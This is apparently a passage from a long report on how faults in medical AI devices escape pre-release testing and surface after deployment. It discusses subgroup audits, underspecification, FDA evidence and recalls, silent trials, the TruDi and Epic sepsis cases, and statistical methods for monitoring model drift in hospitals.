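Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding these groups. The first is for experts to list the subtypes in advance and label the test set accordingly, as they did for the hip fractures, but they will find only the groups they think of. The second is to look for patterns among the model's errors. A radiologist found the chest drain problem this way, but an auditor can easily overlook a very rare group. The third is to let an algorithm sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, a simple algorithm produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of cases had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On a set of bone X-rays, it barely separated the known groups.

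Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) warn in *The medical algorithmic audit* that small subgroups give unreliable results and that testing many of them raises false alarms. They recommend treating a suspicious subgroup result as a lead to confirm in a larger sample. A small subgroup can also hide a real fault. By the rule of three, a model that found all 38 subtle fractures could still have a true miss rate of nearly 8%.

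Later work has focused on groups that do not appear in the records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups in which models fail do not always match the information developers have about their patients. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested algorithms that search for subgroups automatically. The algorithms exposed performance gaps in medical imaging models, in artificial data with known groups and in real data, and the groups they found could help developers reduce those gaps.

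*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a weakness in methods that cluster cases by the model's internal features. Training pushes a network to discard details that seem irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If one of those details causes the errors, the features may no longer contain it. Clustering will therefore find some faults and miss others. No search can find a group that is absent from the test set, so finding a rare subgroup still requires a large sample.

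### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Models trained on those X-rays may not all have the same defect, even though any of them could use the chest drain as a clue. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described how such differences can arise in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on the standard test. Chance then determines which one the developers get, and the models may behave differently on new kinds of input.

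Their medical example was a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team trained ten versions that differed only in the random numbers used in the final stage of training. The versions had similar AUCs on the standard test of 3,712 images, but the AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The smaller sample did not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

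Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates of disease) on each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new camera. A similar experiment with skin photographs gave weaker evidence. Accuracy on one skin type varied more between versions than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), a result that D'Amour and colleagues call exploratory.

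More images from the familiar cameras would probably not have revealed this difference. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to check a particular behaviour that matters in practice, such as performance on a new camera or in one group of patients. Metamorphic tests can serve the same purpose. But a stress test covers only the changes its designers thought to include.

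More recent papers examine how underspecification affects individual patients and research. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that equally good medical models can give the same patient different predictions, which could lead to different treatment. Larger models disagreed less when the added size also improved accuracy. Combining several models and letting the group decline to answer some cases also reduced the problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines claims that one imaging model is better than another. If two training runs of the same model can differ by a statistically significant amount, a significant difference between two competing models could also be luck.

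A hospital's validation results apply only to the trained model that was tested. If the vendor repeats the training with the same code and data, the new version may get the same test score and still behave differently on the hospital's scanner.

### What evidence regulators receive

Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already authorised. The manufacturer does not have to follow new patients in a prospective trial to prove that the product works in the clinic.

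Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined all the AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357, or 2.5%, to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results. For three devices, the trial's main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, only three were linked to trials.

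The 34 trials were labelled "prospective", but four had a retrospective design, according to the paper's breakdown. Twenty-five of the 34 enrolled 500 people or fewer, and only nine reported results for any subgroup.

This count probably misses some testing, because the team found trials through registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries. Abulibdeh and colleagues also caution that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean the FDA's oversight was deficient.

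Counts that include retrospective studies are higher. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports on an analysis of 903 devices, 505 of which (55.9%) had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. Fewer than a third of those studies gave information on sex subgroups, and fewer than a quarter on age. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of the orthopaedic devices it reviewed had a retrospective clinical analysis, 8.6% had a formal clinical trial and 22.8% reported no clinical testing.

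A retrospective study can be good evidence of accuracy, but its size limits which faults it can find. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that FDA summaries gave a sample size for 323 of 691 devices, and the median sample size was 300. Even a perfect result on 300 patients is consistent with a true failure rate of 1%. If a fault affects 1 patient in 2,000, there is an 86% chance that a sample of 300 will include nobody affected by it.

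### Silent trials

A silent trial, which hides the model's output from clinicians, can reveal problems that an archive of old cases may not. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe several such problems. The system may not identify the right patients in time, it may depend on information that is in the archive but does not yet exist when the model has to run, or it may produce a correct result too late to be useful. Their software platform, STEP, manages silent trials in pathology, and three institutions have used it to test a model that predicts a cancer mutation from microscope slides.

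The infant kidney trial shows how this can expose a fault in the data pipeline. When the model's AUC fell to 0.50, it labelled every kidney as obstructed, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The team first tried to correct for changes in the patients, but adding each child's age and the side of the kidney to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51.

The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC of the image-only version rose to 0.84. The original test did not reveal the fault because its images were a random fifth of the same collection that supplied the training images. After retraining on more data, the model had an AUC of 0.92 in a second silent trial, but it still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

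That fault affected every patient, so a small trial was enough to find it. Rare faults are much harder to find. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial of a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital. The trial covered 1,052 admissions in six months. If a fault affects 1 in 2,000 patients, a trial of that size has about a 41% chance of including one of them. At that pace, reaching 6,000 admissions would take almost three years.

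A silent trial also needs ground truth to find wrong answers. The length of a hospital stay is known once the patient goes home, but a missed bleed may go unnoticed unless someone checks the scan. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as AUC. Far fewer described checking the outputs against what clinicians found in the same setting, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist for these trials and that a project called CANAIRI is developing some.

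Hiding an AI's output from clinicians protects patients, but it prevents a trial from measuring how clinicians would respond to that output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British system that ran first in "shadow mode", with its output hidden, so that it could not delay care or lead radiologists to trust a wrong answer. The trial therefore could not show how often radiologists would have caught the system's mistakes. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that finding this out requires an interventional study, in which clinicians see the output and researchers measure what changes.

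Silent trials are also temporary. If the trigger for a latent fault, such as a new type of scanner, arrives after the trial ends, the fault will first affect patients whose doctors are using the AI's output.

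## How hidden faults surface after deployment

A fault that testers missed stays hidden until something triggers it, and hospitals encounter conditions that no test set included. The trigger may be a rare input, a change in the input, a patient outside the intended population, a model update, or a change in clinicians' behavior.

### Rare inputs

A rare input can be an unusual patient, like the one with the metal implant earlier, or an unusual combination of equipment. A combination of equipment triggered a fault in TruDi, the sinus surgery navigation system that shows surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), the system showed the tip in the wrong place when a surgeon used either of two models of curette, a scraping tool, with software version 2.3.1. The possible results included damage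 to the base of the skull and leaking of the fluid around the brain.

The FDA gave the cause as a "software design change", so the fault was probably present as soon as a hospital installed that version. It had no effect until a surgeon used one of those curettes. Such faults are easy to miss because there are so many combinations to test. A company with 20 instruments and five software versions has 100 pairs.

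### Changed inputs

Inputs can also change for every patient at once. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a breast-screening site that upgraded the software on its mammography machines. The AI that read the images had not changed, but the share of women it flagged for more tests tripled, to nearly 50%.

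The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images. This type of AI typically gives each mammogram a score and flags those above a fixed cut-off. If new processing raises all the scores a little, many healthy women's scores move above the cut-off. The site set a new cut-off for the new software, which brought the rate of flagged mammograms back to normal, and the AI still found most cancers.

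Staff noticed this fault because it made extra work. If the upgrade had lowered the scores instead, the AI would have flagged fewer women and missed more cancers, and the first visible effect might have been fewer patients at the clinic.

British screening sites vary enough for this to matter elsewhere. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found a range of processing versions, settings and radiation doses. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI, but *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a direct example. Google's mammography AI found 54.1% of cancers in a test on 115,973 archived mammograms, against 43.7% for the first human reader. When researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care,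 the inputs had shifted enough that the cut-off needed adjusting.

Software that reads patient records can have the same trouble when a hospital adopts a new coding scheme, because the change can create a mismatch like the one behind the QRISK2 errors.

### Patients outside the intended population

The Royal College of Radiologists also describes a busy emergency department that used AI to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool was not designed for children, so it did not move up the scan of a child with a bleed inside the skull, and the radiologist found the bleed several hours later. Adults and children shared one list, where an unflagged scan could mean either that the software had found nothing or that it was not meant to assess the patient.

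The College calls this case both hypothetical and an anonymised clinical example, so it is weak evidence of how often such delays happen. The danger itself is well documented. The College cites a 2022 warning from the American College of Radiology about an AI tool that missed a bleed in a child, and a study that found it unclear whether 41% of AI devices were suitable for children.

In the College's case, the software worked as designed, and the fault was in how the hospital used it. The hospital did not change the model. It fixed the problem by automatically putting every child's head scan at the top of the list.

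### Updates to the model

When a company updates its AI to improve it, the new version can give different answers for the same patient. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that when one department updated a tool that measures lung nodules, small growths that are occasionally early cancers, staff compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

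This comparison cannot show which version was right. Newer versions are often better, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) cites a study in which the later of two versions of a mammography AI was more sensitive than human readers. But even a better version can mislead radiologists during the changeover, because they judge nodules partly by whether they grow. If the old version measured a stable nodule at 100 cubic millimetres and the new one measures it at 130, the nodule appears to have grown by 30%. Running the old scan through the new version would expose the mistake.

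To do that, staff have to know that the software changed. Since October 2024, British regulations have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and CT scans, including the current version and the year it was installed. The year alone is not precise enough to trace a fault. If a tool's results shift in March, a hospital needs the date of the update to tell whether it came before the shift.

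### Changed behaviour by clinicians

In the paediatric case, the radiographer who took the scan saw the abnormality but told nobody, assuming the AI would flag it. Before the hospital had the AI, the radiographer might have phoned the radiologist. The AI had weakened a human safeguard, but this did no visible damage until a patient arrived whom the AI could not assess.

Clinicians can also change the data that a model receives. Many hospital models use records of tests and drugs, which depend on what doctors already suspect. If doctors start waiting for an alert before ordering a test, the model may lose the clue that used to trigger the alert. This risk is hard to observe, and the best evidence on it comes from a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals use.

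### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (University of Michigan, 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations. Only about one in eight of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

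The misses were silent because a patient with undetected sepsis had a low score, just like a patient without sepsis. A nurse might notice one patient who became very ill without an alert, but could not tell from that case that the model missed two in three patients with sepsis. Researchers found the pattern only when they compared scores with outcomes across the whole hospital, three years after the model's release.

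Part of the gap between these results and Epic's came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Another likely cause, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a high score after that order may look accurate in a test but give the doctor no new warning.

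Results also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital system can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. To compare the systems, they set the cut-off at each one so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

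| Health system | Cut-off score needed | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version outperformed the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, at every site. But a hospital can still cause silent failures by copying another hospital's settings. Emory's cut-off of 37, for example, would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, because the model's scores are unreliable then if no blood count is available. The AUCs therefore don't cover these patients, who made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan (last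 column).

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

Wong and colleagues also considered whether the alerts could distort their own test. They counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert that prompted a doctor to order these could therefore help create the diagnosis that made it look correct. The team found no sign of a large effect, since the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived. But all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so this comparison could not show what happens when a hospital first introduces alerts.

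Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by testing the new version in a silent trial of 198,494 encounters. The model's AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They then kept only the predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Under one definition, this lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

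The model therefore seems to get some of its accuracy from doctors' suspicions. The effect may be smaller than the drop suggests, because the restriction also changed the mix of cases, and a measure that gives more weight to correct alerts rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Neither study observed a change in doctors' habits making the model worse, but the lactate result suggests how that could happen.

### Recalls and missing validation

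Recalls can also reveal faults in regulated devices. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes a device; for software, the correction is often an update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). A single problem that affected five products counted as five events.

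Of the events, 109 were diagnostic or measurement errors, the category closest to silent failures. In another 44, software or equipment was slow or stopped working, which users are more likely to notice.

First recalls cluster soon after a device's clearance. Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance. That figure alone could exaggerate how early faults appear, because a device cleared last year can only have had an early recall. Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices that would go a given time without a recall, using a method that allows for shorter follow-up. By this estimate, about 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years, and another 1.7% in the two years after that. The yearly risk fell from 3.4% to about 1.6% and then to 0.9%.

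Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, this ratio would imply a recall rate of about 10% for the others. The analysis adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020.

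Clinical validation probably would have prevented some of the recalls, but the study cannot show how many, because other differences between the devices could also explain the link between missing validation and recalls. For example, a company in a hurry might skip clinical validation and also test its code poorly, and a clinical study would then have left many of its bugs in place. Some recalls also had little to do with the AI. Fourteen events involved physical hazards, and a study of diagnostic accuracy might not reveal a problem such as a loose part.

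Recalls also depend on how many people use a device and how carefully they look for problems, so a faulty device with few users may never be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recall events, with an odds ratio of 5.9. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. The difference could also arise because their products are in more hospitals, where more people can find faults, or because they have larger complaint departments.

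The other large recall study, in which Ren and colleagues followed 903 devices, found a weaker link. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a large effect or none.

Researchers could get closer to the cause by checking, for each recall, whether a clinical study of ordinary size would have exposed the fault. A study of 300 patients might well reveal that a detector misses a third of bleeds, but it would probably not reveal a navigation error that occurs only with one software version and one of two curettes.

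### TruDi and the problem of attribution

TruDi's history shows how difficult it is to find the cause of even obvious injuries. The system had been on sale for about three years when its supplier, Acclarent, added AI in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since the change. These unconfirmed reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. TruDi's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says "no credible evidence" connects TruDi or its AI to any injury.

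Reports rose from fewer than three a year to roughly 25, but the rate per operation can't be calculated without the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi in 4,000 operations before the change and 50,000 after it, eight reports in the first period and 100 in the second would both be 2 per 1,000 operations. Reporting habits can change too. When Acclarent warned hospitals about the curette fault in September 2023, it asked them to report any problems, which may have prompted reports that nobody would otherwise have sent. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

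The next difficulty is that AI is only one part of the system. The manufacturer's 2023 summary for the FDA, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, explains how TruDi locates an instrument:

1. A pad creates a magnetic field around the patient's head.
2. The field induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument, and the system uses this current to calculate the tip's position.
3. The software aligns the patient's head with an earlier CT or MRI scan.
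4. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan, and a tracker on the forehead corrects for head movements.

TruDi's AI does a different job from its instrument tracking. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* names two added features, TruSeg and TruPath. According to Reuters, the software uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and to calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. An AI mistake would most directly cause a wrong label or a bad path. Most of the injury reports instead allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. A problem with the magnetic tracking, the alignment or the display would explain that at least as well as a problem with the AI.

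The curette fault shows that a software change could make TruDi display the wrong position, but the FDA's notice does not mention AI. The fault may not explain the two strokes that led to lawsuits, because Reuters describes both operations as balloon procedures and does not mention a curette. The update that added AI could also have introduced a bug into the navigation code, an explanation that falls between the two sides' positions. In that case, adding AI would have led to injuries even though the model's outputs were correct.

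To settle the question, investigators would first need the number of operations by month and by software version, to see whether reports per operation increased. Even if an increase began with the AI version, another change in the same update could have caused it. To isolate the model's effect, they could compare operations that used the same version with the AI features on and off, allowing for the possibility that surgeons turn them on for harder cases.

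For each injury, investigators would need a record of the software version, the instrument, the alignment error, the AI features in use and the instrument's displayed position. They could then replay the operation with the AI disabled. If the displayed position was still wrong, the AI's output did not cause that error. Scans taken after the injury could show where the instrument had been, and reviewers should assess this without knowing whether the AI was on.

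Some of this information may no longer exist. The manufacturer's summary lists patient data archiving as "not supported" in version 2 of TruDi and as new in version 3, which the FDA cleared in July 2023. The operations in the two lawsuits took place earlier, in June 2022 and May 2023. Pre-release tests cannot replace this information, because the manufacturer used bench tests and simulated operations for version 3 and submitted no clinical data.

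### Why adverse-event reports miss silent failures

The TruDi reports exist because a stroke or a leak of fluid is hard to overlook. Most wrong answers from medical AI are much less visible. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy on medical device regulation, looked for US reports on software-only AI products. It found 244 devices, in ten product categories, with no adverse-event reports or recalls, including 83 that alert doctors to urgent scans and 32 that look for signs of cancer.

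These products make mistakes. Hardian Health thinks it unlikely that nobody uses them and concludes that manufacturers and users are not reporting errors. US rules require manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. A missed bleed may not seem like a malfunction if the manufacturer says the software finds only 93% of bleeds.

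Nobody can report an error without knowing that the output was wrong. The bleed detector in the 2,960-scan study missed 20 bleeds, so a hospital that scans 30,000 similar patients a year could expect about 200 misses. Suppose its radiologists read every scan and catch 180 of the misses. They correct the result, nobody is hurt and they probably file no report. Of the other 20, perhaps ten come to light when the patient gets worse. Doctors might connect five of those with the software and report one, so the FDA would receive one report for about 200 errors.

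Reported faults are likely to be a poor guide to unreported ones, because reports favour errors that are easy to notice and harm that appears quickly. A radiologist can spot a false alarm by looking at the flagged scan and seeing no bleed, but a missed bleed produces no flag to check. Harm during an operation is also easier to connect with a device than a cancer that appears two years after a scan.

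A report can also blame the AI when something else went wrong. Reuters found at least 16 claims that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one. It said problems in displaying data had caused some of the others. The company declined to explain every incident fully, so outsiders cannot check its count.

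Large numbers of reports may even come from careful companies. HeartFlow, which makes software that estimates blood flow to the heart from CT scans, regularly reviews the results and reports possible misses to the FDA, according to Hardian Health. Its product category has 137 adverse-event reports and no recalls, while the 83 urgent-scan products have no reports. The difference probably depends more on who is checking than on which products are safer.

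## Monitoring a deployed model when the correct answers are unknown

A hospital can monitor all its cases together for signs that a model has become less accurate, without waiting for someone to report an error. This can expose a fault that affects many patients, even when each wrong answer looks normal. It rarely shows which patients got wrong answers, so people or other models still need to check individual cases. The main obstacle is that hospitals learn the correct answers late, for only some patients, or never.

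### Inputs, outputs and performance

*Input monitoring* compares the data going into a model, such as patients' ages or the contrast of their scans, with earlier data. *Output monitoring* tracks the model's answers, such as the share of scans it flags. *Performance monitoring* compares the model's answers with the correct ones. It measures what the hospital cares about most, but it is the only one of the three that needs the correct answers.

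Monitors look for changes known as *drift*. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three types. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same, as when a hospital starts to see younger patients. In *label shift*, the condition becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter. In *concept drift*, the correct answer for the same input changes.

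A model's inputs can shift without hurting its performance. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict which patients on general medical wards would die within 14 days, then tested it on each half-year up to the end of 2021. The patients changed over that time, and the share who died ranged from about 3% to 4.5%. But the model's performance hardly fell, so any alarm about the changed inputs would have sent staff looking for a problem that did not exist.

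Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of new clinical guidelines that change the correct label for the same patient. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, the same kinds of patients could arrive with the same blood pressures and blood counts, and the model would give them the same scores. Monitoring the inputs and outputs would not reveal a change, but the new definition would make some previously correct answers wrong.

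Output monitoring can catch a sudden change, like the tripling of flagged mammograms after the software upgrade, but it can miss a fault that adds equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed. A detector finds 90 of them and raises 36 false alarms, so it flags 126 scans. If it later finds only 80 and raises 46 false alarms, it still flags 126.

Even performance monitoring can miss a problem if it uses the wrong measure. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven models that predict acute kidney injury for nine years. The models' AUCs held steady, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of injury. A doctor who treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would have treated too many or too few patients.

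### Monitoring as a hypothesis test

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as a series of statistical tests with known error rates. Let M₀ be the model's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that the hospital will tolerate. The test starts from the assumption that nothing important has changed:

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

The hospital raises an alarm only if the new data would be unlikely under that assumption.

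A hospital can test inputs in a similar way. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. If 40% of last year's patients were under 60 and 55% of this month's are, the gap at age 60 is 15 percentage points. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for a shift in the data first, and testing whether performance has suffered only if there is one. That saves effort, but a hospital that tests performance only after detecting a shift in the inputs would miss the change in the definition of sepsis.

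Any such test can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. Because monitoring continues, a later test may detect a fault that an earlier one missed, but more patients get wrong answers in the meantime.

A hospital that tests one model every week at the 5% level can expect 2.6 false alarms a year. With 20 models it can expect one a week, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms across many monitors at once. But a stricter test needs more data, so it takes longer to detect a real fault.

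### How long it takes to notice a fall in sensitivity

Suppose a hospital sees ten patients a day with a bleed inside the skull. Its detector used to find 90% of bleeds, but after a scanner upgrade it finds 80%. The hospital wants a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of bleeds it has to check is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

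The two square roots reflect how much a sample varies by chance when the true sensitivity is 90% and when it is 80%. The normal distribution gives 1.645 for the 5% target and 0.84 for the 80% target. The divisor is the size of the fall, so halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of bleeds needed.

If experts establish the correct answer for every scan, the hospital collects the 69 bleeds it needs in a week. If they do so for a random 5% of scans, they find one bleed every two days, and the test takes about 20 weeks. The last column of the table shows how many bleeds the software misses in that time beyond those it would have missed anyway.

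| Fall in sensitivity | Bleeds needed | Time if experts check every scan | Time if they check 5% | Extra misses if they check 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 2 days | 6 weeks | 80 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 7 days | 20 weeks | 138 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 25 days | 72 weeks | 253 |

Radiologists would catch many of these misses if they read every scan themselves.

A lower alarm threshold detects a fall sooner but causes more false alarms. The formula is an approximation, but the exact probabilities are easy to calculate. If the hospital raises an alarm at 12 or more misses among 69 bleeds, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the fall. If it raises one at 11 or more, the chances are 8% and 84%.

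Checking fewer scans a day spreads the work out but does not reduce it. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, experts have to read about 690 scans to find 69 bleeds, which takes about 58 hours at five minutes a scan. Checking only the scans that the software flagged would be much quicker, but it would not reveal any of the bleeds the software missed.

### Using the radiology report as the answer

Radiology already has a reference that takes less work to obtain, because a radiologist normally writes a report on every scan. In *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues describe a system that compares these reports with the output of a commercial bleed detector. They built it because most hospitals that buy AI cannot measure its performance themselves and have to rely on the vendor.

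The system works as follows:

1. The bleed detector sends each result to a database as well as to the hospital's usual systems.
2. When the radiologist finishes the final report, the system adds it to the database.
3. Five small language models read the report's conclusion and decide whether it describes a bleed. An answer that at least three of them give becomes the reference.
4. The system compares the detector's results with these references, updates its performance figures, and lists the disagreements for staff to inspect.

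Over nine months it processed about 16,000 brain scans from 18 hospitals and 35 scanners, far more than experts could have re-read. At the 10% prevalence used above, about 1,600 of those scans would show a bleed.

The language models can make mistakes too. Flanders and colleagues used *kappa* to measure how well the models agreed with each other. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.73 for the group, which is fairly high, but other comparisons ranged from 0.14 to 0.78, so at least one model was much less consistent with the rest. The team removed weak models. They also compared the group's answers with expert readings of some reports, which is necessary because five models can misread a report in the same way.

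The final report may arrive hours after the AI's result, which is too late to correct an urgent case but soon enough to detect drift. It is also much faster than waiting for a biopsy or for a patient to get worse. But like the reference in the 2,960-scan study, it leaves out bleeds that both the radiologist and the software missed.

The AI's output may also influence the radiologist's report. Suppose the detector's sensitivity has fallen to 80%, so it flags 80 of 100 bleeds. A radiologist who cannot see its output reports 95% of the bleeds, whether or not the detector flagged them, which gives 76 flagged bleeds and 19 others. The measured sensitivity is 76 out of 95, or 80%, which is correct. Now suppose the radiologist can see the output, confirms all 80 flagged bleeds, and overlooks half of the other 20 because the software had not flagged them. The measured sensitivity is now 80 out of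 90, or 89%, which hides most of the fall from 90%, even though the radiologist now misses 10 bleeds instead of 5.

Real radiologists may be less easily swayed than this. A hospital could find out by hiding the AI's output for a random sample of scans until the radiologist has finished the report. If the software also decides which scans radiologists read first, hiding its output would delay urgent cases in the sample, and the hospital would have to weigh that delay against the value of the test.

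### A manual audit for collapsed lungs

Hospitals without such a system can monitor on a smaller scale by hand. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an example audit for software that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. In the audit, the software first runs in shadow mode and then with its results visible to clinicians.

In the simple version, staff collect every X-ray that the software flagged over a set period, then review each image and its report to see whether the flag was right. They also check whether emergency doctors had recognised the collapsed lung before the radiologist's report arrived. The review gives the share of flags that were correct but not the sensitivity, because staff never look at unflagged X-rays.

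In the fuller version, staff search all the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compare them with the software's results. An expert then settles each disagreement. This reveals many of the software's misses and shows how many cases the software could have added to those that radiologists found. If there are 100 confirmed cases, and the software flagged four that the original reports missed, the College's "enhanced detection rate" is 4%.

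The audit can detect drift without establishing the correct answer in every case. The College suggests that full expert review may be unnecessary if staff use the same method each time and look for changes in the rate of disagreement. In its example, disagreement between the software and the radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, so staff review the affected cases and monitor the software more closely.

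Such a rise is stronger evidence of a real change when the audits include more cases. With 100 cases in each audit, disagreements would increase from three to eight, and chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 6% of the time. With 500 cases in each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The College leaves sample sizes and alarm thresholds to local departments, so each department has to do this calculation itself.

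A change in disagreement also does not show whether the software or the radiologists changed. The software may have become worse, or a new group of radiologists may be missing more cases. Disagreement may also fall in the live phase because radiologists see the software's answers and start to copy its mistakes. They wrote their shadow-phase reports without seeing those answers, so the shadow phase is not a fair baseline for the live phase.

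### D3M: monitoring without any correct answers

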